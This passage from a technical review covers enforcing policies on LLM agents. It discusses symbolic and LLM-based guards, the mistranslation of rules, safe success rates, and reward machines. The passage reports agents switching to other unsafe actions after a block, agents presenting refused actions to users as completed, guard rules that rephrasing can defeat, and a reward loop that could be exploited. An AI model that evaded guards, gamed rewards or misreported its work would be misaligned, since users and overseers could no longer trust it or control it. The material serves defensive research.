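No airline requirement needs temporal logic, not even the confirmation rule, which concerns the order of events, because a program can turn that order into a condition on the current state. If the booking system shows the customer a confirmation screen just before it cancels, it already has the customer's answer and does not have to search the trace. The PDDL description of cancelling did much the same by storing `agreed` in the state.

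The total of 74% depends heavily on the medical policy, which supplies nearly half of the requirements and was not written by a hospital. Hong and colleagues did not build checks for ten of its 34 enforceable requirements because they lacked the medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. These ten count as enforceable in the sense that an expert could probably write the rules. However, the list of guardrails may be incomplete, so Hong and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound.

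### What no guardrail can enforce

The other 33 requirements mostly concern what the agent says. Some set its tone, such as requiring a medical assistant to stay neutral. Others forbid it to invent information or set the order of a conversation. For example, the airline agent must ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip. A program can enforce the order of tool calls, but the agent asks these questions in ordinary text, not through tool calls.

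The rest require common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program can detect when the agent tries to issue a travel certificate, but exact rules cannot determine whether "this has ruined my holiday" counts as asking.

Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "a voucher for the trouble" would get nothing. To enforce the order of questions, developers could split the agent into two parts, one of which collects the customer's details before handing over to the other. This stays closer to the original rule but requires rebuilding the agent.

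### Why another count finds most airline rules out of reach

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a figure that looks much less favourable. It splits the airline policy into 43 requirements. By its count, a guard that has access only to the arguments of the proposed tool call cannot check 29 of them (67%). Of these, 15 depend on the dialogue, 10 on information the agent must have read earlier with a tool, and 4 on both. The 14 that the guard can check include the limit of five passengers per booking, because the call lists the passengers.

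The two counts differ mainly because Hong and colleagues let a program use more than the arguments. It can also query the database, show the customer a screen and inspect the form of the agent's output. The table below lists five airline rules with PolicyGuard's label for each and, where one exists, a way for a program to check the rule.

| Rule | What PolicyGuard's count says it depends on | How a program could check it |
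|---|---|---|
| At most five passengers per booking | Arguments | Count the passengers in the call |
| No cancellation once a flight has been flown | Earlier read | Look up the reservation |
| An explicit yes before any change | Dialogue | Show a confirmation screen |
| No tool call in the same turn as a message | Dialogue | Inspect the form of the turn |
| No compensation unless the customer asks | Dialogue | None, without interpreting the request |

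A program with access to the arguments and the database could therefore decide 24 of the 43 requirements (56%). To get closer to Hong and colleagues' 82%, developers have to put parts of the conversation into a form a program can read. When Hong and colleagues built their guardrails to test whether agents still completed their tasks, they added parameters to 6 of τ²-bench's 16 tools. For example, the cancellation tool also takes a customer ID, which the program compares with the owner of the ticket.

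The agent fills in these parameters and can get them wrong. Suppose the cancellation tool also asked for the customer's reason. A program could check that the insurance covers illness, but not that the customer had mentioned being ill. Because of this same grounding problem, the 82% should not be read as the share of rules that a program can enforce without trusting the agent.

Kang and colleagues also prove that a guard limited to the call itself must make mistakes if the right decision depends on what came before. Let A be the proposed call, H the conversation and tool results so far, and p the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. The guard sees only A and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its smallest possible average squared error is:

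```
E[ p(1 − p) ]  +  E[ Var(p | A) ]
```

The part on the left is the error that remains even with the full history. The part on the right is the extra error from ignoring the history, which grows with the variation in p among histories that lead to the same call. Suppose agents make the same booking call 100 times, and the customer has agreed in 50 of those cases. A guard with access to the full history makes no error, but without it the best a guard can do is output 0.5 every time, for an average squared error of 0.25.

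The theorem applies to both programs and language models because it concerns the information available to the guard. Giving a symbolic guard access to the dialogue does not solve the problem, because it still has to interpret the words. Kang and colleagues give the example of PCAS, a rule-based monitor that can read the messages but whose published airline policy matches keywords, so a customer who phrases things differently can defeat it. PolicyGuard instead has a language model read the whole conversation and judge each call that would change something. It can handle requirements such as the one on compensation, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee.

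### Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning

Even when a program could enforce a requirement, someone has to write the rule, and increasingly a language model does this. Suppose the model translates the requirement to get a yes before cancelling as:

```
always ( cancel(r) → eventually confirmed(r) )
```

The formula is grammatical and uses the right predicates, but it has "eventually" where the correct version has "once". It requires the yes to come after the cancellation instead of before it, so it accepts the violating trace from the first section and rejects the obeying one. A checker would enforce this wrong rule without raising an error, and a report of "no violations" would give false assurance.

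Kang and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in a checklist that GPT 5.4 had generated from the airline policy for PolicyGuard, even though a language model had already reviewed it against the policy. In their manual comparison, the checklist stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and covered 8 only partially, some of them too strictly. It omitted the ban on changing cabin class after the customer has flown any part of the trip, and it gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of the policy's four.

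The checklist is in ordinary language, but a program that enforced it would repeat both mistakes, allowing a forbidden cabin change and charging a customer for a bag that should be free. PolicyGuard reduces this risk by also giving its language model the original policy, which a purely symbolic guard could not interpret.

### How accurately language models translate

Dantas and colleagues cite two rates of correct translation into PDDL as evidence of a bottleneck. Both come from *Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues first published in July 2024. It gives language models a planning problem described in English and asks for the PDDL version. GPT-4o got 24.8% right without further training. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, got 34.2% right after Zuo and colleagues trained it on the task.

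The test has to be strict because a planner can solve the wrong problem. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem with a solution, but most of those problems did not match the description. To check for a match, a program turns the model's answer and the correct answer into graphs, with nodes for the objects and for the facts about them. It adds any facts that must hold whenever the goal does, then looks for a one-to-one match between the two graphs. Many of the errors came from declaring types of objects, which two of the three sets of problems did not use.

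Newer models do far better on this test. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) reran about 60 of the problems, allowing up to three attempts with feedback. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, depending on whether it saw a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. The cheaper gpt-4.1-mini got 27% to 42%. On harder problems involving time or numbers, the two stronger models matched the reference answer in only 7% to 25% of cases, but this is a stricter measure because a correct answer can differ from the reference.

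These results provide little evidence about how well models can translate policy documents. The problems come from simple domains, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, and the models received a correct description of the available actions. They only had to write the starting state and the goal. To translate an airline's policy, a model also has to choose the predicates, find the exceptions and identify which sentences are rules.

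Translation into temporal logic is closer to this task. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates technical requirements from thirteen fields, including aviation, medical devices and finance. A fairly small language model (3 billion parameters) first rewrites each requirement in a restricted English with fixed keywords such as "always" and "until". A conventional program then converts this into a formula, so any misunderstanding must come from the language model.

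Another program tests whether the formula is satisfiable (at least one trace obeys it) and non-trivial (at least one trace breaks it). If a formula fails either test, the system tries to repair it. Quansah and Bonnah also used these tests as a training reward, and without that training the share of correct translations fell from 27.8% to 18.2%. The reward seems to have helped the system produce formulas with the right meaning, even though it didn't measure meaning.

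Even so, the system scored only 27.8%, although its formulas passed all the checks 86.2% of the time. The checks missed 71.6% of the wrong translations. In a sample of 100 of these, the most common mistake was applying an operator to the wrong part of the formula, followed by confusing similar operators such as "until" and "weak until". The system beat the general-purpose models in the comparison, the best of which scored 15.4%, but those models dated from 2024. Today's models would probably score higher, given the improvement on Planetarium. The checks would still miss errors, because a wrong formula can be consistent.

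### ShieldAgent and the lost guarantee

ShieldAgent, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, then arranges them into temporal-logic circuits for probabilistic reasoning. Before an agent acts on a website, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and checks the action against them. Kang and colleagues note that ShieldAgent's tests did not include long conversations with a customer.

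Hong and colleagues object that systems like this cannot guarantee anything, because language models either write the rules or help apply them. Their example is ShieldAgent, in which a language model helps retrieve the rules and run the checks.

The objection is strongest when a model takes part in each decision, because the system may treat the same action inconsistently. A model that only drafts the rules is less of a problem. People can correct the draft, as LEANGUARD's developers did, and a program then applies the fixed rules. This guarantees the operator that the agent will obey those rules, but not that the rules express the original policy. Hand-written rules have the same limitation, since people also misread policies. But a model can produce hundreds of plausible rules in minutes, and reviewing them properly takes much longer.

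### From English to Cedar in AgentCore

Companies can already buy a service that drafts rules in this way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service enforces rules at runtime, using Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. An operator can write Cedar directly or describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it.

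An example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* allows refunds of less than $200, and only for users with the role of refund agent. In simplified form, the Cedar rule is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The role comes from the user's login, and the amount comes from the arguments of the tool call. According to AWS, AgentCore allows a call if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. This resembles LEANGUARD's admission formula, but without the separate requirements.

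Before the operator adopts a translated rule, AgentCore checks that it fits the tools' actual parameters. It then uses automated reasoning, which can establish facts about every possible request without testing each one, to check whether the rule is too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. A condition such as "the amount is below 200 or at least 200" holds for every refund, so it restricts nothing. "Below 200 and above 500" can never hold, so a permit with that condition would never allow a refund. AWS describes the process as a feedback loop between the language model and the reasoning tools.

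These checks can catch serious blunders, but they don't compare the rules with an independent record of what the operator meant. If the model writes 2,000 instead of 200, the rule still allows some refunds and refuses others, so the checks would not flag it. The same is true if the operator meant "up to $200" but the rule excludes a refund of exactly $200. A missing rule, such as the ban on cabin changes after a flight, is even harder to detect because the remaining rules may be flawless. AWS's announcement describes the generated policies as "semantically aligned with your intent", but the checks cannot establish that. NeuroNL2LTL's checks missed errors for the same reason, though they were for a different language, so their 71.6% miss rate does not carry over to Cedar.

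A rule like the one for refunds also covers only part of a typical policy. It can use only the customer's login and the arguments of the call, and the airline's cancellation tool has no argument for whether a flight has been flown. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer version that translates whole policy documents into "Dogwood" policies, which can express more than limits on a tool's inputs. Companies can therefore enforce more kinds of rules, but there is also more text that the language model could mistranslate.

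AgentCore can also run a policy in a log-only mode, which records each decision without enforcing it. An operator might discover the wrong refund limit this way, but only if the log contains a refund between $200 and $2,000 and somebody compares that decision with the original English rule.

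## Whether agents still finish their tasks when actions are blocked

Even a correct rule can leave a customer without help if the agent gives up after a guard blocks its call. Experimental results differ on how often this happens. In one 2026 study, agents with a guard completed almost no tasks safely, but in four others, guards that run as ordinary programs mostly left task completion unchanged or raised it.

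### The safe success rate

Dantas and colleagues judge enforcement mainly by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule:

```
safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken
                    ---------------------------------------------
                                     all tasks
```

The ordinary success rate includes tasks that the agent completed by breaking a rule. The unsafe success rate is the share of tasks completed this way.

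Suppose an agent attempts one forbidden action in each of 100 tasks, and a guard blocks 94 of them. The agent finishes 4 of the blocked tasks in a permitted way and fails the other 90. In the 6 tasks where the guard misses the violation, the agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. The guard has stopped 94% of the violations, but the success rate is 10% and the safe success rate is only 4%.

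These numbers alone don't show that the guard did any harm. If the agent would have completed 60 of the tasks without the guard, breaking a rule each time, then the guard cut the success rate from 60% to 10% but raised the safe success rate from 0% to 4%.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three setups. In the basic setup, the agent's tool calls ran directly. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that reviewed each action before it ran. The third added rules from the policy document to the verifier's prompt. Conversations were limited to 15 turns with GPT-OSS-20B and 30 with GLM-4-9B.

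The guard in this study was a language model, not a symbolic check. When it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last attempt ran anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations.

In the retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. But the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and setup, partly because agents turned to other unsafe actions. The table compares the basic setup with one where the verifier had the policy rules.

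| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

In Sah and colleagues' experiment, adding the verifier barely changed the ordinary success rate, and the safe success rate was already close to zero without it. The experiment therefore does not show that blocking made agents fail tasks they would otherwise have completed. Across the two setups with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7% of conversations where the only setback was a rejection and 21.3% of those with no setback.

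The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. In retail, nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes still involved a violation (20.9 of the 21.5 points). One type of violation appeared in 93.7% of this model's retail conversations. In the example Sah and colleagues describe, this violation occurs in a lookup call, and the verifier is instructed to approve all lookups. The 94% probably covers a narrower set of violations than the final audit. A symbolic guard with the same gap in its rules would miss the same violations.

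The "tax" in the title is clearest in the amount of computation. The setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the basic one, although the planner used some of the extra tokens.

### Four tests of symbolic guards

Four other groups tested guards written as code on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Hong and colleagues used the guardrails from their study of enforceable requirements. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a monitor with rules written in the logic language Datalog. Reddy and colleagues put their four small checking programs, or gates, in front of the tools. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules for a program to enforce. All four guards send the agent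 the reason for blocking a call.

| Study | Model | Airline success, no guard | Airline success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
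| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 39% | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | 75.5% |

The groups used different simulated customers and versions of the tasks, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable.

In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, Hong and colleagues' agents without guardrails broke an enforceable rule in 52% of airline tasks with GPT-4o and in at least 20% with GPT-5. With guardrails, they broke none of these rules, so by that count their safe success rates were 48% with GPT-4o and 70% with GPT-5.

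Neither airline gain is statistically significant, since each agent attempted the 50 tasks only once. With guardrails, GPT-5's completion rate as an in-car assistant rose significantly, from 59% to 72%. It also rose significantly on medical records, from 59% to 67%, but agents that wrote their own web requests instead of using ready-made tools had already reached 64% without guardrails. The experiment gives good evidence that guardrails don't greatly reduce task completion, but weaker evidence that they generally improve it.

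**FORGE.** A Datalog program consists of facts and rules for deriving more facts. In simplified form, FORGE's versions of the two airline rules about cancelling are:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a, r), not UserConfirmed().
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a, r), HasFlownFlight(r).
```

`:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". FORGE blocks action *a* if it can derive `Deny(a)` from either rule. A rule can refer to itself, so it can follow chains of influence. For example, an event counts as tainted if it depends on another tainted event, no matter how many steps earlier the untrusted text entered. Evaluation always ends if the set of facts is finite.

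In Datalog, anything the program can't derive counts as false. A missing confirmation therefore blocks a cancellation, but a missing flight record does not trigger the second rule. To handle this, FORGE also requires the agent to look up the reservation before cancelling it. Its confirmation rule is looser than LEANGUARD's, because an earlier yes from the customer counts even if it concerned a different reservation.

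Palumbo and colleagues ran each of their three models four times on every airline and retail task, with and without FORGE. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. They then separated the combinations of task and model in which FORGE had denied at least one call from those in which it had denied none:

| Domain and group | Combinations | Success, no FORGE | Success, FORGE |
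|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, some denial | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no denial | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, some denial | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no denial | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The gains occurred where FORGE intervened. Each row compares the same tasks and models, so easier tasks can't explain the difference. Consistency also improved, with the chance of succeeding in all four attempts rising from 6.1% to 51.5% in the airline group with denials.

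Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the airline gates with gpt-4o-mini. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they reran the experiment with 15 new attempts per task, the overall gain was again about 12 percentage points. They did not repeat the gpt-5.2 experiment, and its gain is only just statistically significant.

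Nearly all of the benefit came from the gate that checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The audit found all 161 of its rejections correct. In one task, the customer makes a false claim to get a forbidden cancellation. The gate reads the database, so the claim doesn't affect its decision. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once.

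Zhang and colleagues' gate raised Qwen3-235B's success by 15 points, a statistically significant gain, while refusing 33 calls across 24 of 100 conversations. With Qwen3.6-35B, it refused only 12 calls in 200 conversations, and the small rise in success could be chance.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different measures. The symbolic studies mainly report ordinary success, and Sah and colleagues' verifier hardly changed ordinary success either. The safe success rate also depends on which rules count. Hong and colleagues count only the rules their guardrails enforce. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE does not enforce the ban on making several tool calls at once. About a third of the airline turns with tool calls broke this ban, with or without FORGE, so counting this rule would lower the safe success rate.

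A guard can also make an agent safer without raising its benchmark score. In 17 of Palumbo and colleagues' retail runs without a guard, the agent looked at product data before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

How much a guard helps seems to depend less on a model's strength than on how often the model attempts actions that the guard can recognise as forbidden. GPT-OSS-20B and gpt-4o-mini both completed between 20% and 30% of airline tasks without a guard, but only gpt-4o-mini improved with one. Zhang and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of unguarded conversations and found forbidden actions in 24% of those with Qwen3-235B and 24% with gpt-4.1-mini, but in only 3.5% with Qwen3.6-35B and 3% with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. FORGE's airline results fit this explanation. It denied calls in 19 of the 50 tasks with GPT-5.2, 12 with Claude and 2 with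 Gemini, and GPT-5.2 gained the most while Gemini gained nothing.

Longer conversations do not seem to be the problem. Sah and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations from 10 to 80 turns in steps. Going from 15 to 30 turns added 2 points to the success rate, and longer limits added nothing. The safe success rate stayed near zero throughout. These results do not show what would happen in much longer tasks, where an agent might have to undo many steps after a denial.

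Feedback after a denial probably helps agents finish their tasks. Hong and colleagues read their agents' traces and concluded that error messages led agents to try a permitted alternative. LEANGUARD's agents had a task completion rate about two points higher with feedback than with denials alone. But Sah and colleagues' verifier also gave reasons, so a lack of feedback cannot explain why their results look worse.

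Zhang and colleagues tested how much it helps to give the agent information without the gate's strict block. In one version, the program showed Qwen3-235B the relevant facts and which rules applied, but let every call run. In another, it returned a forbidden call with a warning, but let the call run if the agent repeated it. The success rate was 52% in the first version, 49% in the second and 54% with the gate, and these differences could be due to chance. The agent carried out 4 forbidden changes in the first version, 8 in the second and none with the gate. Most of the improvement in task completion may therefore come from the information, while the block guarantees that forbidden changes are not carried out.

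The timing of feedback to the agent also affects what the user is told. In a separate test with simulated projects, Zhang and colleagues' gate at first notified the agent of each refusal one turn late. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused actions then appeared to the user as completed. Notifying the agent immediately eliminated these false reports without changing the success rate.

Blocking can help an agent finish a task only if some permitted course of action leads to success. There often is one in τ²-bench's airline domain, because the correct outcome is to change nothing in 24 of the 50 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' version. If the agent attempts a forbidden change in one of these tasks, the block keeps the database correct, and the agent only has to explain the refusal. Even then, the agent may not recover. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini,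 which failed all five attempts.

Palumbo and colleagues found that enforcing policies with FORGE greatly reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a test of indirect prompt injection. GPT-4o completed 83.7% of the ordinary tasks without FORGE. It completed 62.5% under a policy that checked whether the user had asked for an action and where its target came from, and only 33.2% under a stricter policy from an earlier system, FIDES, which forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Both policies cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to below 1%. The monitor and model were the same under both policies, so the difference in task completion came from how many legitimate actions each policy blocked.

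Wrong decisions by the guard have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate that relied on a language model's judgement, using PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent must notice when each planned task is due. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, although about 17 of those choices were correct, and the agent's score fell from 0.63 to 0.55. Rules in code can be wrong too. When a language model translated the airline policy a second time, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49 changes in the benchmark's correct solutions, while the rules used in the experiment blocked none.

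A guard also helps less when the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when Reddy and colleagues added their gates. The drop could be due to chance, but they traced most of it to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

### How certain the evidence is

In their August 2026 systematic review, Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in the studies they cover, but they rate its certainty as Very Low, the bottom level of the GRADE scale for evidence, because it rests on one study that nobody has independently replicated. This rating means further research is likely to produce substantially different figures. Seven of the review's nine main claims have the same rating, each based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

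Several independent groups have evidence that guards can preserve or improve task completion, but most of it comes from the same 50 airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues looked for another benchmark where tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error and the tasks lead agents to attempt those changes. They found none that met all their criteria.

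## Reward machines written by foundation models

A guard can stop an agent from cancelling a booking without asking first, but the agent is just as likely to try again in the next conversation. If developers use the same rule to compute a training reward, the agent can learn to ask. A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes such a reward when the order of events matters. Experts have usually written reward machines by hand, but researchers have recently used foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs) to write them.

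### Rewards that depend on history

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, meaning that the reward for an action depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. The rule "confirm, then cancel" breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent sees only the airline's database, which looks the same before and after the customer says yes. Its reward is 1 for cancelling after a yes and −1 for cancelling without one. If half of the customers have said yes, the average reward for cancelling is 0. More training doesn't help, because the agent's input is the same in both cases.

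A reward machine keeps track of the parts of an agent's history that matter. Without one, an LLM agent can still use the conversation in its prompt, and other agents can use a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the history forward from step to step. But these agents have to learn which parts matter, often from a single reward at the end of the task.

Reward machines date from 2018. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refined their original definition. In its simple form, a reward machine has five parts:

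```
U     a finite set of states
u0    the initial state, which belongs to U
F     a set of terminal states, where the machine stops
δu    (current state, predicates true now) → next state
δr    (current state, predicates true now) → reward
```

A separate labelling function, L, grounds the machine by supplying its predicates. It takes the environment's state before the action, the action, and the state afterwards, and returns every predicate that is now true.

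The learner then treats the environment state *s* and the machine state *u* as one combined state. When action *a* changes the environment from *s* to *s'*, the machine moves to δu(*u*, L(*s*, *a*, *s'*)) and gives the reward δr(*u*, L(*s*, *a*, *s'*)). The next combined state and the reward depend only on the current combined state and the action, so the Markov property holds again and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work.

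A machine for "confirm, then cancel" needs three states: `u0` (no yes yet), `u1` (yes received) and `end`.

| Current state | Predicate | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `u0` | `confirmed(r)` | `u1` | 0.2 |
| `u0` | `cancel(r)` | `end` | −1 |
| `u1` | `cancel(r)` | `end` | 1 |
| `u0` or `u1` | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

Here is the machine's response to the obeying and violating traces from the first section:

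| Step | Successful trace | New state | Reward | Failed trace | New state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | agent looks up *r* | `u0` | 0 | agent looks up *r* | `u0` | 0 |
| 1 | agent asks for a yes | `u0` | 0 | agent asks for a yes | `u0` | 0 |
| 2 | customer confirms | `u1` | 0.2 | agent cancels *r* | `end` | −1 |
| 3 | agent cancels *r* | `end` | 1 | customer confirms | stopped | none |

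Both traces leave the same final database, but their rewards total 1.2 and −1. The agent can now learn to wait in `u0` and cancel in `u1`.

The small reward for a yes encourages progress, but the agent could exploit it if the developers added a transition from `u1` back to `u0`, with no penalty, for customers who change their minds. The agent could then earn 0.2 repeatedly by getting a customer to agree, withdraw and agree again. A reward of −0.2 for the withdrawal removes this incentive.

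Toro Icarte and colleagues showed that an algorithm with access to the reward machine can also learn more from each step by working out what reward the same action would have produced in every other machine state. It can then learn from a single cancellation that cancelling is bad in `u0` and good in `u1`. But a finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place.

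### How ARM-FM writes a machine

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write both the machine and its labelling function. One of their tasks is DoorKey, in which an agent on a grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and proposes a machine. A second prompt has a model act as critic, looking for missing events, unnecessary states and rewards that the agent could exploit. The generator revises the machine over several rounds, and a person can take over from the critic in any of them. For DoorKey, with one name shortened, the result was:

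```
u0  has_key      → u1    0.2
u1  door_open    → u2    0.3
u1  not_has_key  → u0   −0.2
u2  at_goal      → u3    1.0
```

The model then writes a Python function to detect each event. `has_key` checks the simulator's record of what the agent is carrying, and the door function searches the whole grid for an open door.

The model also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another program turns the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The learner receives this embedding along with its view of the environment. If the learner has learned to pick up a red key, it can reuse much of that behaviour for a blue one, even when the instruction comes from a different reward machine.

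During training, the detectors run after every action, the machine changes state if an event has occurred, and the machine's reward is added to the environment's. The agents are neural networks that learn by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose moves such as "turn left". They are not LLM agents, and GPT-4o is used only before training begins, so the results are only indirect evidence about LLM agents. Other researchers have trained LLM agents with scores from temporal-logic formulas.

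### Results and mistakes in the machines

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested four groups of environments, each with a different learning algorithm:

| Environment | Algorithm | Result without the machine | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (keys and doors) | DQN | No progress on the three hardest tasks | Near-perfect reward on all three |
| Craftium (mining a diamond in a 3D world) | PPO | Minimal progress | Learned the whole sequence |
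| Meta-World (robot arm) | SAC | Lower success on most tasks | Higher success on most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid (up to ten tasks at once) | Rainbow DQN | Failed as tasks were added | High success even with ten tasks |

ARM-FM was also compared on MiniGrid with DQN plus a curiosity reward, with the LLM agent ReAct, and with rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. None of these made progress on the three hardest tasks. But ARM-FM had an advantage in this comparison, because its detectors could read the simulator's internal data and passed some of it to the learner through the machine's state and rewards.

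In the XLand experiment, removing the machine rewards but keeping the embeddings made performance fall quickly as the number of tasks grew. With the rewards but no embeddings, the agent learned several tasks but struggled because it didn't know which subgoal was current. It needed both to do well on ten tasks. In another demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third, built from familiar subgoals, without more training.

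GPT-4o sometimes needed human help to write the reward machines. In one task, the machine did not account for the agent dropping the key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. The first robot-arm rewards led the arm to grasp an object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled them. GPT-4o needed no help with the diamond task, perhaps because its training had covered how games like Minecraft work.

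Creus Castanyer and colleagues sketch a proof that a machine's extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if no loop through the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the condition on loops. In the DoorKey machine, for example, picking up the key and dropping it earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

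The published robot-arm machine contains a loop that lets the arm collect reward repeatedly without finishing the task. The arm earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. Each round therefore earns 0.2, and enough rounds would earn more than finishing the task. The trained arms may never have found this loop, but because the reward is written as an automaton, a short program could have found it before training by adding up the rewards around each cycle.

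Checking the automaton would not reveal a bad detector. In one MiniGrid task, GPT-4o's function for "entered the goal room" only tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. The function includes a comment describing this as an "example check".

### Detecting predicates from images

A robot with a camera has no simulator data, so *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) replaces the Python detectors with a vision-language model. An LLM writes the predicates and the reward machine, and the vision-language model determines which predicates are true in each image. The vision-language model only needs to recognise what the current image shows, such as an open drawer or a red box, because the reward machine's state tracks what happened earlier.

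The model sometimes makes mistakes, and a single false detection could move the machine to the wrong state for the rest of the task. RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. Suppose the machine is certainly in `u0`, and there is a 10% chance that the event leading to `u1` happens at this step. The detector reports 90% of real events and also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. If it reports the event, the two explanations are equally likely:

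```
event happened:    0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
false alarm:       0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
belief in u1:      0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5
```

If the transition is worth 0.2, the agent receives 0.1, the increase in its expected total reward. The belief also reflects physical constraints. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report that the drawer is open cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked.

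Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM on twelve tasks and compared it with three methods that had no reward machine. One imitated recorded behaviour, and the other two had a vision-language model judge the whole task. RM-VLM had the highest success rate on all twelve tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, and its last column gives the results of training with perfect detection.

| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM, perfect detection |
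|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit six objects in order of colour | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot: open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot: close and lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Robot: put a cube in a drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| 3D world: collect three boxes in order | 21% | 74% | 75% |

The vision-language model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer or window, which explains most of the failures on the locking task. The belief helped when detection was imperfect. Success at opening the drawer and window fell from 98% to 59% when the machine treated every detection as correct.

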